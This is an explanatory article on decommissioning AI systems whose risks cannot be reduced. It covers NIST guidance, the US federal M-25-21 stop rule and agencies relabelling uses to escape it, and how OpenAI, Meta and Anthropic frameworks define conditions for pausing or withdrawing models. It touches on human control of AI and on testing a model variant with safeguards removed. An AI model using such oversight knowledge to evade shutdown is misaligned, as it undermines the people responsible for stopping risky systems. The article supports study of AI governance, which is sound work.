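# Decommissioning an AI system that poses unmitigable risk: conditions, approval and the handling of its data

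## What it means to decommission an AI system

Decommissioning an AI system means permanently ending its service according to a plan and deciding what happens to its parts and records. Engineers treat this as the last stage in the life of any system, after planning, development, implementation, and operation and maintenance. An organisation may decommission a system because it costs too much or because a better one is available. Some rules also require an organisation to decommission an AI system when nobody can reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Those cases raise harder questions about who decides, what test they apply, and what happens to everything the system leaves behind.

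As a hypothetical example, a welfare agency uses a tool to screen housing benefit applications. The tool marks each application "likely eligible", "likely ineligible" or "unclear", and caseworkers start from that mark. The software company that built the tool is its developer (the "provider" in EU law). The agency, which uses the tool in its own work, is the operator (the "deployer").

### Six steps that go by the name of shutdown

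If a newspaper reported that the agency had "shut down" its screening tool, the report could mean any of these:

| Step | What happens to the screening tool | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a feature | The agency turns off the "likely ineligible" mark and keeps the rest | Yes, with a change of settings |
| Suspension | All screening stops, and caseworkers read applications unaided until someone meets set conditions | Yes, by design |
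| Withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the tool to new agencies; existing customers carry on | Yes, supply can resume |
| Recall | Agencies that already have the tool must also stop using it, or the developer disables it for them | Usually, if the developer still has a working version |
| Decommissioning | The agency ends the service for good, moves its staff to another process and stores or disposes of the parts | Not intended, though possible while the parts survive |
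| Deletion | Someone erases the model, the records or both | No, once the last copy has gone |

In these terms, the US government order of June 2026 led to a suspension, taking two of the AI company Anthropic's models offline for about 18 days.

How far a recall reaches depends on where the software runs. If agencies use the tool over the internet, the developer can end all use by closing access on its own servers. If they have installed it on their own machines, the developer has to persuade or compel each of them to stop using it.

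Decommissioning and deletion are the two terms most important to distinguish. A decommissioned tool may be kept in storage for years, and official advice often favours this. *Manage*, a chapter of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to "decommission and preserve" components that they cannot update well enough to use again. However, NIST uses the term "decommissioning" more loosely than the table does. It refers to "temporary and/or permanent decommissioning", and the temporary kind is a suspension.

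### What remains after the switch

The agency's technical staff can stop the running service quickly. Almost everything else is still there afterwards.

The model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, are stored on the developer's servers and perhaps on the agency's too. Other customers may also hold copies, and if the developer published the weights openly, so may people it cannot identify. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The logs record which applications the tool read, what mark it gave each one and when. The user data are the applications themselves, including the incomes, addresses and family circumstances that people disclosed to get help with their rent. The documentation includes test results, design notes and the agency's own risk assessment. Other systems also depend on the tool. For example, the agency's payment software may open a file whenever it receives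 a "likely eligible" mark, and it will need another trigger once the marks stop.

NIST's *Govern*, a companion chapter, adds smaller items that an organisation may need to understand or rerun a retired system: its past predictions and explanations, the intermediate form in which it held its inputs, and usernames and passwords. These items are useful to thieves as well as investigators. *Decommission*, part of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for public bodies, says that a structured approach to decommissioning lowers the risk of unauthorised access or a data breach.

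Under the Australian standard, decommissioning covers the entire production system and is distinct from retiring a single model or dataset during the system's life. If the developer swaps the screening tool's model for a newer one and the service continues, the developer has retired the old model but not decommissioned the system. The distinction matters when the risk comes from somewhere other than the model, for instance from caseworkers who stop reading an application once they have seen the mark, because a new model would not remove that risk.

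### Mitigation, residual risk and risk tolerance

NIST's chapters of advice accompany its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. A typical method multiplies the two (risk ≈ impact × likelihood) and places the score on a scale, sometimes as simple as red, amber and green. A mitigation is any measure that lowers either factor.

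Suppose the screening tool leads the agency to refuse 200 eligible families a year. The agency lowers the likelihood of a wrong refusal by having a second caseworker reread every negative result, which catches three in four errors. It lowers the severity by speeding up appeals, so that a wrongly refused family waits two weeks for its money instead of four months. The residual risk is that fifty families a year are still wrongly refused and wait two weeks.

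Risk tolerance is the level of residual risk that a rule or a decision-maker accepts. NIST defines it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". An agency prepared to accept sixty such errors a year keeps the tool, but one prepared to accept only twenty has to find another mitigation, even though the tool and the fifty families are the same. If no available measure reduces the errors to that level in the time allowed, the risk is unmitigable, though different rules formulate this test differently.

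Who sets the risk tolerance therefore matters a great deal, and NIST declines to set it. It says tolerance depends on context and will change with systems, policies and norms. Organisations should follow existing rules for their sector and, where there are none, define a reasonable level themselves. But the agency then decides how much risk to accept, while applicants bear the wrong refusals. NIST recognises that residual risk directly affects end users and communities, and says organisations should document it for the system's buyers and users. A family can cite that documentation but has no say in the level of risk the agency tolerates.

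Measuring the risk is also difficult. NIST warns that a developer and an operator may use different metrics, that the developer may not be open about its own, and that the operator may not notice that its particular use creates risks the developer never considered. NIST also defines residual risk in two ways. The main text of its framework defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, whereas *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that lists the outcomes an organisation should reach, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read strictly, the second definition could exclude the fifty refusals, because the agency did mitigate that risk, only not enough. The first definition is more useful for deciding whether to shut a system down.

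### Retirement for age and retirement for risk

NIST lists five situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system. One is simply that the system has reached the end of its lifetime. The other four concern risk:

- the risks that the organisation has identified exceed its tolerance thresholds;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible mitigations do not satisfy law, regulation, norms or standards;
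- monitoring reveals an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a feasible mitigation in time.

Under the item about capacity, the same tool could properly stay in use in one town and be decommissioned in the next, because a large agency may be able to pay for the second caseworker when a small one cannot.

In an ordinary retirement, the agency picks a convenient date, runs the old tool alongside its replacement, and then closes the old one. An agency retiring a system because of risk can seldom do this. There may be no replacement. If families have already gone to court, the logs are evidence, and the agency may be under a legal hold, a duty to keep records it would otherwise delete. The developer may also insist that it can fix the fault and ask for another month.

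### What NIST asks organisations to have ready

Govern 1.7, one of two entries in NIST's framework that deal with decommissioning, calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. NIST cautions that "irregular or indiscriminate termination or deletion" can raise an organisation's risk, since regulators may require it to keep the system's records and investigators may later want to examine the system. NIST therefore suggests writing a policy in advance that covers user and community concerns, business continuity, dependent upstream and downstream systems, data retention, possible investigations and the move to a replacement. The policy should also specify where the organisation stores a retired system and for how long.

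Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes do not match its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. NIST suggests that the organisation set thresholds for deactivation in advance and keep a backup process ready, which for the welfare agency might mean having enough caseworkers to read applications without the system. NIST also suggests preserving materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review when the system is deactivated, then looking for the root cause and setting criteria that an updated component must meet before it goes back into use.

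Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, got its own supplement in July 2024. There NIST names five factors to weigh when decommissioning such a system:

- data retention requirements;
- data security, including leaks after the system has closed;
- dependencies between the system and other data, devices or AI systems;
- the use of open-source data or models;
- users' "emotional entanglement" with the system.

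The last of these is unlikely to arise with a benefits tool, but people grow attached to chatbots. The supplement also calls for a communication plan that gives those affected the reasons for a deactivation, any workarounds and someone to contact. In addition, it calls for a procedure for escalating an incident to the organisation's risk management authority once the incident meets the criteria for deactivation.

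NIST gives slightly different advice in different places on how firmly organisations should act. One suggested action reads, in full, "Decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances." In the framework itself, NIST is less firm. When a system's risk is unacceptable, for instance because serious harm is close or under way or a catastrophe is possible, it wants organisations to safely stop building and using the system "until risks can be sufficiently managed". This is an open-ended suspension, and NIST does not say how long an organisation may look for a fix before it has to give up. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) quote the same passage in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, and urge developers of the largest models to set risk-tolerance thresholds and apply them in each major decision to go ahead or stop.

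The framework is voluntary, so an organisation can adopt Govern 1.7 without Manage 2.4, or adopt neither. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI for "super intelligence"), for public comment on 9 December 2026.

### A stage that few have studied

NIST's documents describe what organisations should do, but it is much less clear what they actually do. That gap prompted the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) to open a two-year project on 13 March 2026. UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) criticises the "opacity around decommissioning practices" for AI systems, especially military ones, and argues that it leaves the understanding of their life cycle incomplete. UNIDIR is concerned because every system eventually stops being fit for purpose, and operating it after that creates safety and legal risks. It hopes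 the work will contribute to international technical standards.

The project must first establish when software has reached the end of its life. A vehicle's owner can see it rust, but software changes over time without wearing out, so an operator cannot rely on age or visible decay to decide when to stop using it. Some years earlier, the project's leader, Zena Assaad (2022), had noted that software developers borrowed the early stages of the engineering life cycle but left out the last ones. Assaad wrote that the purpose of decommissioning a product is to protect it and the systems around it, and to reduce running costs and hazards.

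UNIDIR also asks what forms decommissioning can take, and whether repurposing is one of them. The Australian standard counts the repurposing of components as part of decommissioning. This suits a system retired because of age better than one retired because of risk. If the welfare agency closes its screening tool because the model treats some families unfairly, and then uses the same model to select households for fraud checks, the hazard remains even though the service has ended. Military systems are also difficult because the armed forces and civilian companies share data and infrastructure, so one side may still be using a component that the other has retired.

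### Who should decide

The guidance does not specify who should have the power to decommission a system when its risks stay too high. There are three views. One is that the operator should decide, because it sees the system at work on real cases and is accountable for how it uses the results. Another is that the developer should decide, because it built the model, usually controls the weights and can run tests that its customers cannot. The third is that a public authority should decide, because the operator and developer both have reasons to keep the system running while other people bear much of the residual risk.

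## The operator's duty to fix a system or stop using it

The argument for leaving the decision with the operator starts with the operator's knowledge of how the system is used. A software company can test a tool that marks benefit applications on sample cases, but the welfare agency using it knows that many applicants have no payslips, that caseworkers skim files when the backlog grows, and how often its appeals office reverses a refusal. The agency can change how staff use the marks without changing the model. It can also stop using the tool quickly, because its caseworkers read applications before the tool arrived and could do so again. The agency already answers for the result, because a family that loses its benefit appeals to the agency, whichever company wrote the software.

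An operator might still put off an awkward decision, particularly once it has paid for the system. A rule can address this by setting a deadline for the operator to either show that it has managed the risk or stop using the system. US federal agencies have worked under such a rule since April 2025, and its deadline passed on 3 April 2026, so there is now some evidence of how operators behave.

### The federal rule, step by step

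The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum better known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, issued it. The memorandum applies to AI that agencies build, buy or use, except AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices. OMB wrote most of it to speed up AI adoption, and the stop rule is a condition on that expansion.

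An agency first has to work out which of its uses are high-impact. OMB defines these as uses in which the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
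- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB also presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding requests for public benefits. The presumption would cover the welfare agency's tool if a federal agency ran it. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. Having a human reviewer is not enough by itself, since OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

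For each high-impact use, the agency must then carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to mitigate its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it.
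3. Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to document that they had done all this. For any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Because the duty covers only the "AI functionality", an agency can turn off the automatic marks and keep the case-management software around them. OMB does not explain "safely" and, unlike the Australian decommissioning standard, does not set out steps for closing a system.

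OMB sets a separate duty near the front of the memorandum, with no deadline. Agencies "must cease the use of the AI" where "proper risk mitigation is not possible". An agency can meet the deadline and still breach this duty. Suppose the welfare agency completes all seven practices and learns from its monitoring that the fifty wrong refusals a year remain. It has met the deadline rule, because none of the practices sets a ceiling on residual risk and the impact assessment only requires somebody to sign off on that risk. Whether the agency must stop depends on the undated duty, and OMB does not specify who judges that mitigation is impossible or by what measure. Conversely, the deadline rule requires an agency to switch off an accurate and useful tool if it never trained the operators. The April deadline therefore tested whether agencies had followed a procedure, and could not show how many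 federal systems pose a risk that nobody can reduce.

M-25-21's predecessor, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, more explicitly required agencies to stop using an AI system "as soon as is practicable" if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. Its deadline was 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year, and OMB granted extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 has no extensions, but OMB postponed the deadline for everyone by sixteen months when it replaced M-24-10. A fixed deadline therefore does less to prevent delay than it seems to if the office that set it can replace it with a later one.

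### Pilots and waivers

An agency that is not ready has two lawful alternatives to switching the system off. The first is to run it as a pilot. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot.

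The second is a waiver. After a written risk assessment, the chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system if compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

The operational ground is the more troubling of the two, because the more an agency depends on a poorly tested system, the stronger its case for a waiver. The official who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. But a waiver lifts only the requirements in its own part of the memorandum. OMB put the duty to stop using a system in a different part, so the official cannot waive it. Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer wider power. According to FedScoop's *What's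 new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the department's new policy lets the officer waive any requirement in the directive, even for uses the directive prohibits.

### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a federal technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* includes their answers and the inventories that agencies had posted.

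| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others back in pre-deployment or retired |
| Labor | It had paused or discontinued every use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
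| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot now retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | It had not needed to terminate anything | No risk levels for any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records system relabelled "not high-impact"; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
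| Energy | No reply | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory relabelled "not high-impact" |

The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor had posted an update. Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July 2026. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department fell short of even the administration's minimal standards.

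Veterans Affairs looks like the best example of operator control. It had the most high-impact systems of any agency, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the deadline evidently made it account for each one. Labor may have gone further, but outsiders cannot check because its spokesperson gave no number and its previous inventory did not identify risk levels to compare with the new one.

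The EPA was plainly in breach because it had not switched off its remaining system, a deployed high-impact use that did not meet the requirements. OMB's memorandum sets no penalty for this. No agency in FedScoop's account identified a system it had closed because it could not reduce the risk.

The late agencies had some excuse, as Homeland Security had worked through more than 50 days of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a legal deadline that everyone knew about. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

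### The federal inventory

Each year agencies list their AI uses, and OMB combines the lists. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally from OMB's own file, divides them by stage:

| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No stage in the tally | 338 |

Agencies labelled 445 of these uses high-impact, about 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55. Justice and Homeland Security, two of the departments that had nothing to show in April, together accounted for 38%. The number of agencies is uncertain. AI Analytics counts 41, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56.

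The 314 retirements are weak evidence that the stop rule works. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency marks a use as retired if it appeared in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since discontinued its development or use, so the count can include projects that never reached the public. The inventory has no field for why the agency stopped, so a tool that staff found useless looks the same as one that harmed people. Agencies had to submit these inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025, more than three months before the stop rule's deadline, and most of the retirements were probably ordinary turnover. Agencies can remove a use from the inventory after listing it as retired for one year.

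The inventory also provides evidence on whether operators answer to the people affected. According to AI Analytics, agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. They reported that one was in progress for 78 and that the requirement did not apply to 34, and they gave no answer for the other 317. Some of those 317 may still have an appeal process, because OMB requires answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses and an agency may have set up a process without reporting it. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% still lacked some of the required risk information.

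### Changing the label instead of the system

Switching off the tool is the expensive way to comply, because the welfare agency would immediately need more caseworkers. If the agency instead decides that the tool is not high-impact after all, the seven practices no longer apply and the service continues as before.

OMB has also made it easier to remove a presumed label. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do so, with a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can remove the label by sending a written explanation to the chief AI officer, who gives it to OMB on request. Waivers still carry most of the old requirements, which may be why agencies hardly use them. The one FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the Department of Energy had labelled that tool not high-impact anyway.

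Returning a system to pilot status offers similar relief, because pilots are exempt from both the minimum practices and the public risk fields. FedScoop did not report any agency doing exactly this. The nearest case is Veterans Affairs, which moved some of its four uses back to pre-deployment, a status that OMB reserves for systems in development or acquisition. The department did what the rule intends if clinicians and staff stopped using those systems, but the change of status alone does not prove that they stopped.

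Relabelling was not widespread among the more than 1,000 uses that Brookings matched across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained it. But the 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

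Whether a use counts as high-impact can depend on the phrase "principal basis", which agencies apply inconsistently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled uses "not high-impact" when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label while noting that the output was not the *sole* basis. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact are not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls the principal-basis test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because that is much easier to establish.

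### When relabelling is correct

Some of these changes, such as those to Energy's two Copilot uses, were probably right. An office assistant that drafts documents and writes code is not normally used to decide anyone's rights, and OMB counts both tasks among the everyday uses that agencies may report in bulk. If Oak Ridge's staff use Copilot this way, the original label was wrong. Wrongly treating such a tool as high-impact also takes testing and review time away from riskier systems.

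The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, believes that agencies too often label AI uses as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, called agencies "overly cautious" for treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected that an agency may not have to apply the safeguards even when an AI system assesses a candidate, summarises the application and recommends a decision, which clearly affects who gets the job. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, makes a similar complaint about Homeland Security, which she says relies on human review to avoid the higher-risk label.

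OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) directs agencies to identify "what in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. A use of AI can be "not high-impact" if an official reads the underlying record, would reach the same result from the source documents and records the reasons. If officials ratify the AI's output without that independent review, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, whatever its written procedures say. OPM applies this test only to hiring, and its views are not official OMB determinations, but the same test would work for benefits or policing.

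A written explanation can describe a careful review that nobody carries out. The welfare agency could run an experiment to test whether its caseworkers decide independently of the tool. Suppose the tool marks 1,000 applications "likely ineligible". Caseworkers who see the mark refuse 950 of them, while colleagues who read the same files without the mark refuse 800. The mark then accounts for about 150 refusals, and the agency can hardly claim that its staff decide independently. If both groups refuse about 950, the relabelling is much easier to defend. Without the second group, the agency could not tell whether caseworkers agree with the tool because they see the mark or because the tool is accurate.

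Evidence that is easier to collect would also help. Logs can show whether caseworkers opened the documents before deciding, and for how long. The date of a new label matters, as does what else changed at the time. If an agency changes a label the week before a deadline without changing how staff work, the new label deserves more suspicion than one that follows a new review procedure. For a system that returns to pilot status, the most useful facts are how many people it still affects, whether they can opt out and when the pilot ends. The federal inventory has a field for the date a pilot began, but none for the rest of this information.

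An outside reviewer can also disagree with an agency about whether a use is high-impact. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses, but its inspector general found a pilot, missing from the inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact and managers did not, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general seems to be right, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The agency accepted all six resulting recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

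### Operators with little to fall back on

The case for operator control also assumes that the agency can return to its old methods, and staff cuts have made this less certain. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that he would let AI agents work unattended only with minimal privileges and close network monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human oversight at the same event, so his was not a settled government view. Still, if the welfare agency has let go the caseworkers who used to read applications, switching off the tool means nobody reads them, and families who qualify wait for their rent money. The agency could then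 sincerely argue that compliance would be an unacceptable impediment to its operations, and apply for a waiver.

Operators may also know less about their systems than the argument requires. Brookings found that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed an origin. OMB allows an agency without access to the code, model or data to test a system by sending it queries and checking the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. These tests may show how often the benefits tool is wrong, but the agency will usually need the developer to explain why and to say whether a fix exists.

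## Shutdown at the developer's own judgement

The developer can usually answer those questions because it knows how it trained the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also act on the answers for every customer at once. These advantages are greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because some of their dangers arise before anyone outside the company has used them.

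A developer can act quickly on the results of its own tests. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra did so well at hacking tasks over a few days of internal tests that the company could not rule out its highest risk rating. OpenAI reached that conclusion one night and announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had no customers yet, so no operator could have made that decision, and a government would have had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the risk.

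Developers can also test versions of a model that customers never see. OpenAI runs its tests on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to find out what a criminal could do after defeating the safeguards. Outsiders who test the public product learn mostly how good those safeguards are.

These are good reasons to let developers shut down their own systems, which few people would dispute. It is much less clear that a developer's decision to keep a system running should be final.

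### How a frontier safety framework works

Many developers have written rules for themselves about when to stop, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company began a trial that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, when METR compared their frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

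Most of the frameworks follow a similar sequence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it runs as follows:

1. **Capability threshold.** OpenAI defines levels of dangerous ability. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The level below is "High".
2. **Required safeguards.** A model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
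3. **Residual-risk judgement.** Staff report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.
4. **Decision.** The group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and may accept the residual risk. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

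A model that crosses a threshold can still be released if the company judges its safeguards good enough, even if the model would be extremely dangerous without them. The third step, judging the safeguards, therefore matters most, but OpenAI gives no figure for how unlikely severe harm must be. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

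Elon Musk's company xAI will deploy a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check numbers like these more easily than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". However, a company can set itself lenient thresholds, and a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet xAI's threshold for honesty.

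### What the companies promise to halt

METR found that nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight set conditions for halting its development:

| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both deployment plans and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment plans only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
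| Neither | Cohere |

These totals include promises of very different strength. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its threshold until it has adequate safeguards. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable. This implies that it would otherwise hold the model back, but it does not explicitly promise to. In one example, about publishing a model's weights, DeepMind could find the security adequate if it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks.

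The promises also mostly cover models that nobody is using yet. A company that holds back a release loses time and expected income. Withdrawing a model from service also breaks things that customers have built, like the payment software that waits for the benefits tool's "likely eligible" mark. A company might well agree to delay a release but balk at withdrawing a model that customers rely on.

In the passages METR quotes on halting deployment, only Anthropic explicitly provides for removing a model already in service. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a rule that it must restrict deployment when it cannot achieve the necessary mitigation. That rule could cover a model already in service, as could Microsoft's pause, but neither company says so explicitly. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The review might lead OpenAI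 to withdraw a model, but the commitment does not require it to.

For a developer that publishes its weights, as Meta's framework allows, the decision before release is the last one it can enforce.

### How Meta changed its promise to stop

In its first framework, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical risk threshold if Meta could not mitigate the risk, and to take the measures listed in a table. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has a nearly identical sentence that still refers to the table but omits the promise to stop development, and Meta has also rewritten the table.

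| Risk level | First framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development; resume only after identifying adequate mitigations | "Develop with Mitigations": continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

The change is smaller than the missing words suggest, because Meta's first framework already allowed development to resume and the second still requires Meta to stop if the risk stays too high. Below the new table, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The first framework was less strict, requiring Meta only to *identify* adequate mitigations. Meta also expects that the limits on access to such a model's weights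 would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so work on it would largely stop anyway.

Version 2 is also broader in other ways. The first framework reserved the critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model can also reach that level if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one, which is an easier condition to meet. Meta has also added loss of human control over AI to the dangers it covers, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

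Meta has weakened the default. It previously said it would stop and then look for a way to continue, but the new wording allows it to continue if it finds that its conditions hold. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a company that has to stop first is under more pressure to resolve the doubt. The phrase "within acceptable levels" also leaves more room for judgement than the explanation below the table.

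### How Anthropic dropped its rule on removing models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed more. Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect in May 2025. It required a set of stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic found that a model needed these safeguards and could not supply them at once, it would take the following steps:

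- It would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for a particular subject. Among the measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that changed least for customers.
- If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk of misuse, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold.
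- If the problem was that thieves might steal the model, and no interim measure was adequate, it would delete the weights.
- It would not train models of equal or greater capability until it had the ASL-3 security measures in place.

De-deployment was a suspension, because Anthropic could bring the model back once it met the standard. Anthropic expected that these stronger restrictions would "rarely be necessary", but it had committed to removing a model that customers were using.

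Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and contains neither the promise to de-deploy nor the promise to delete. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on deployment and development. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

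Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
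- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until it matches their safety measures.

In the more likely situation between these two, several companies are close together and some are careless, and Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Readers of the February rewrite had wondered whether it could still pause, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in an April note on the policy's web page that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit. This permits a shutdown without requiring one. Two of its models did go offline in June 2026, but on the orders of the US government.

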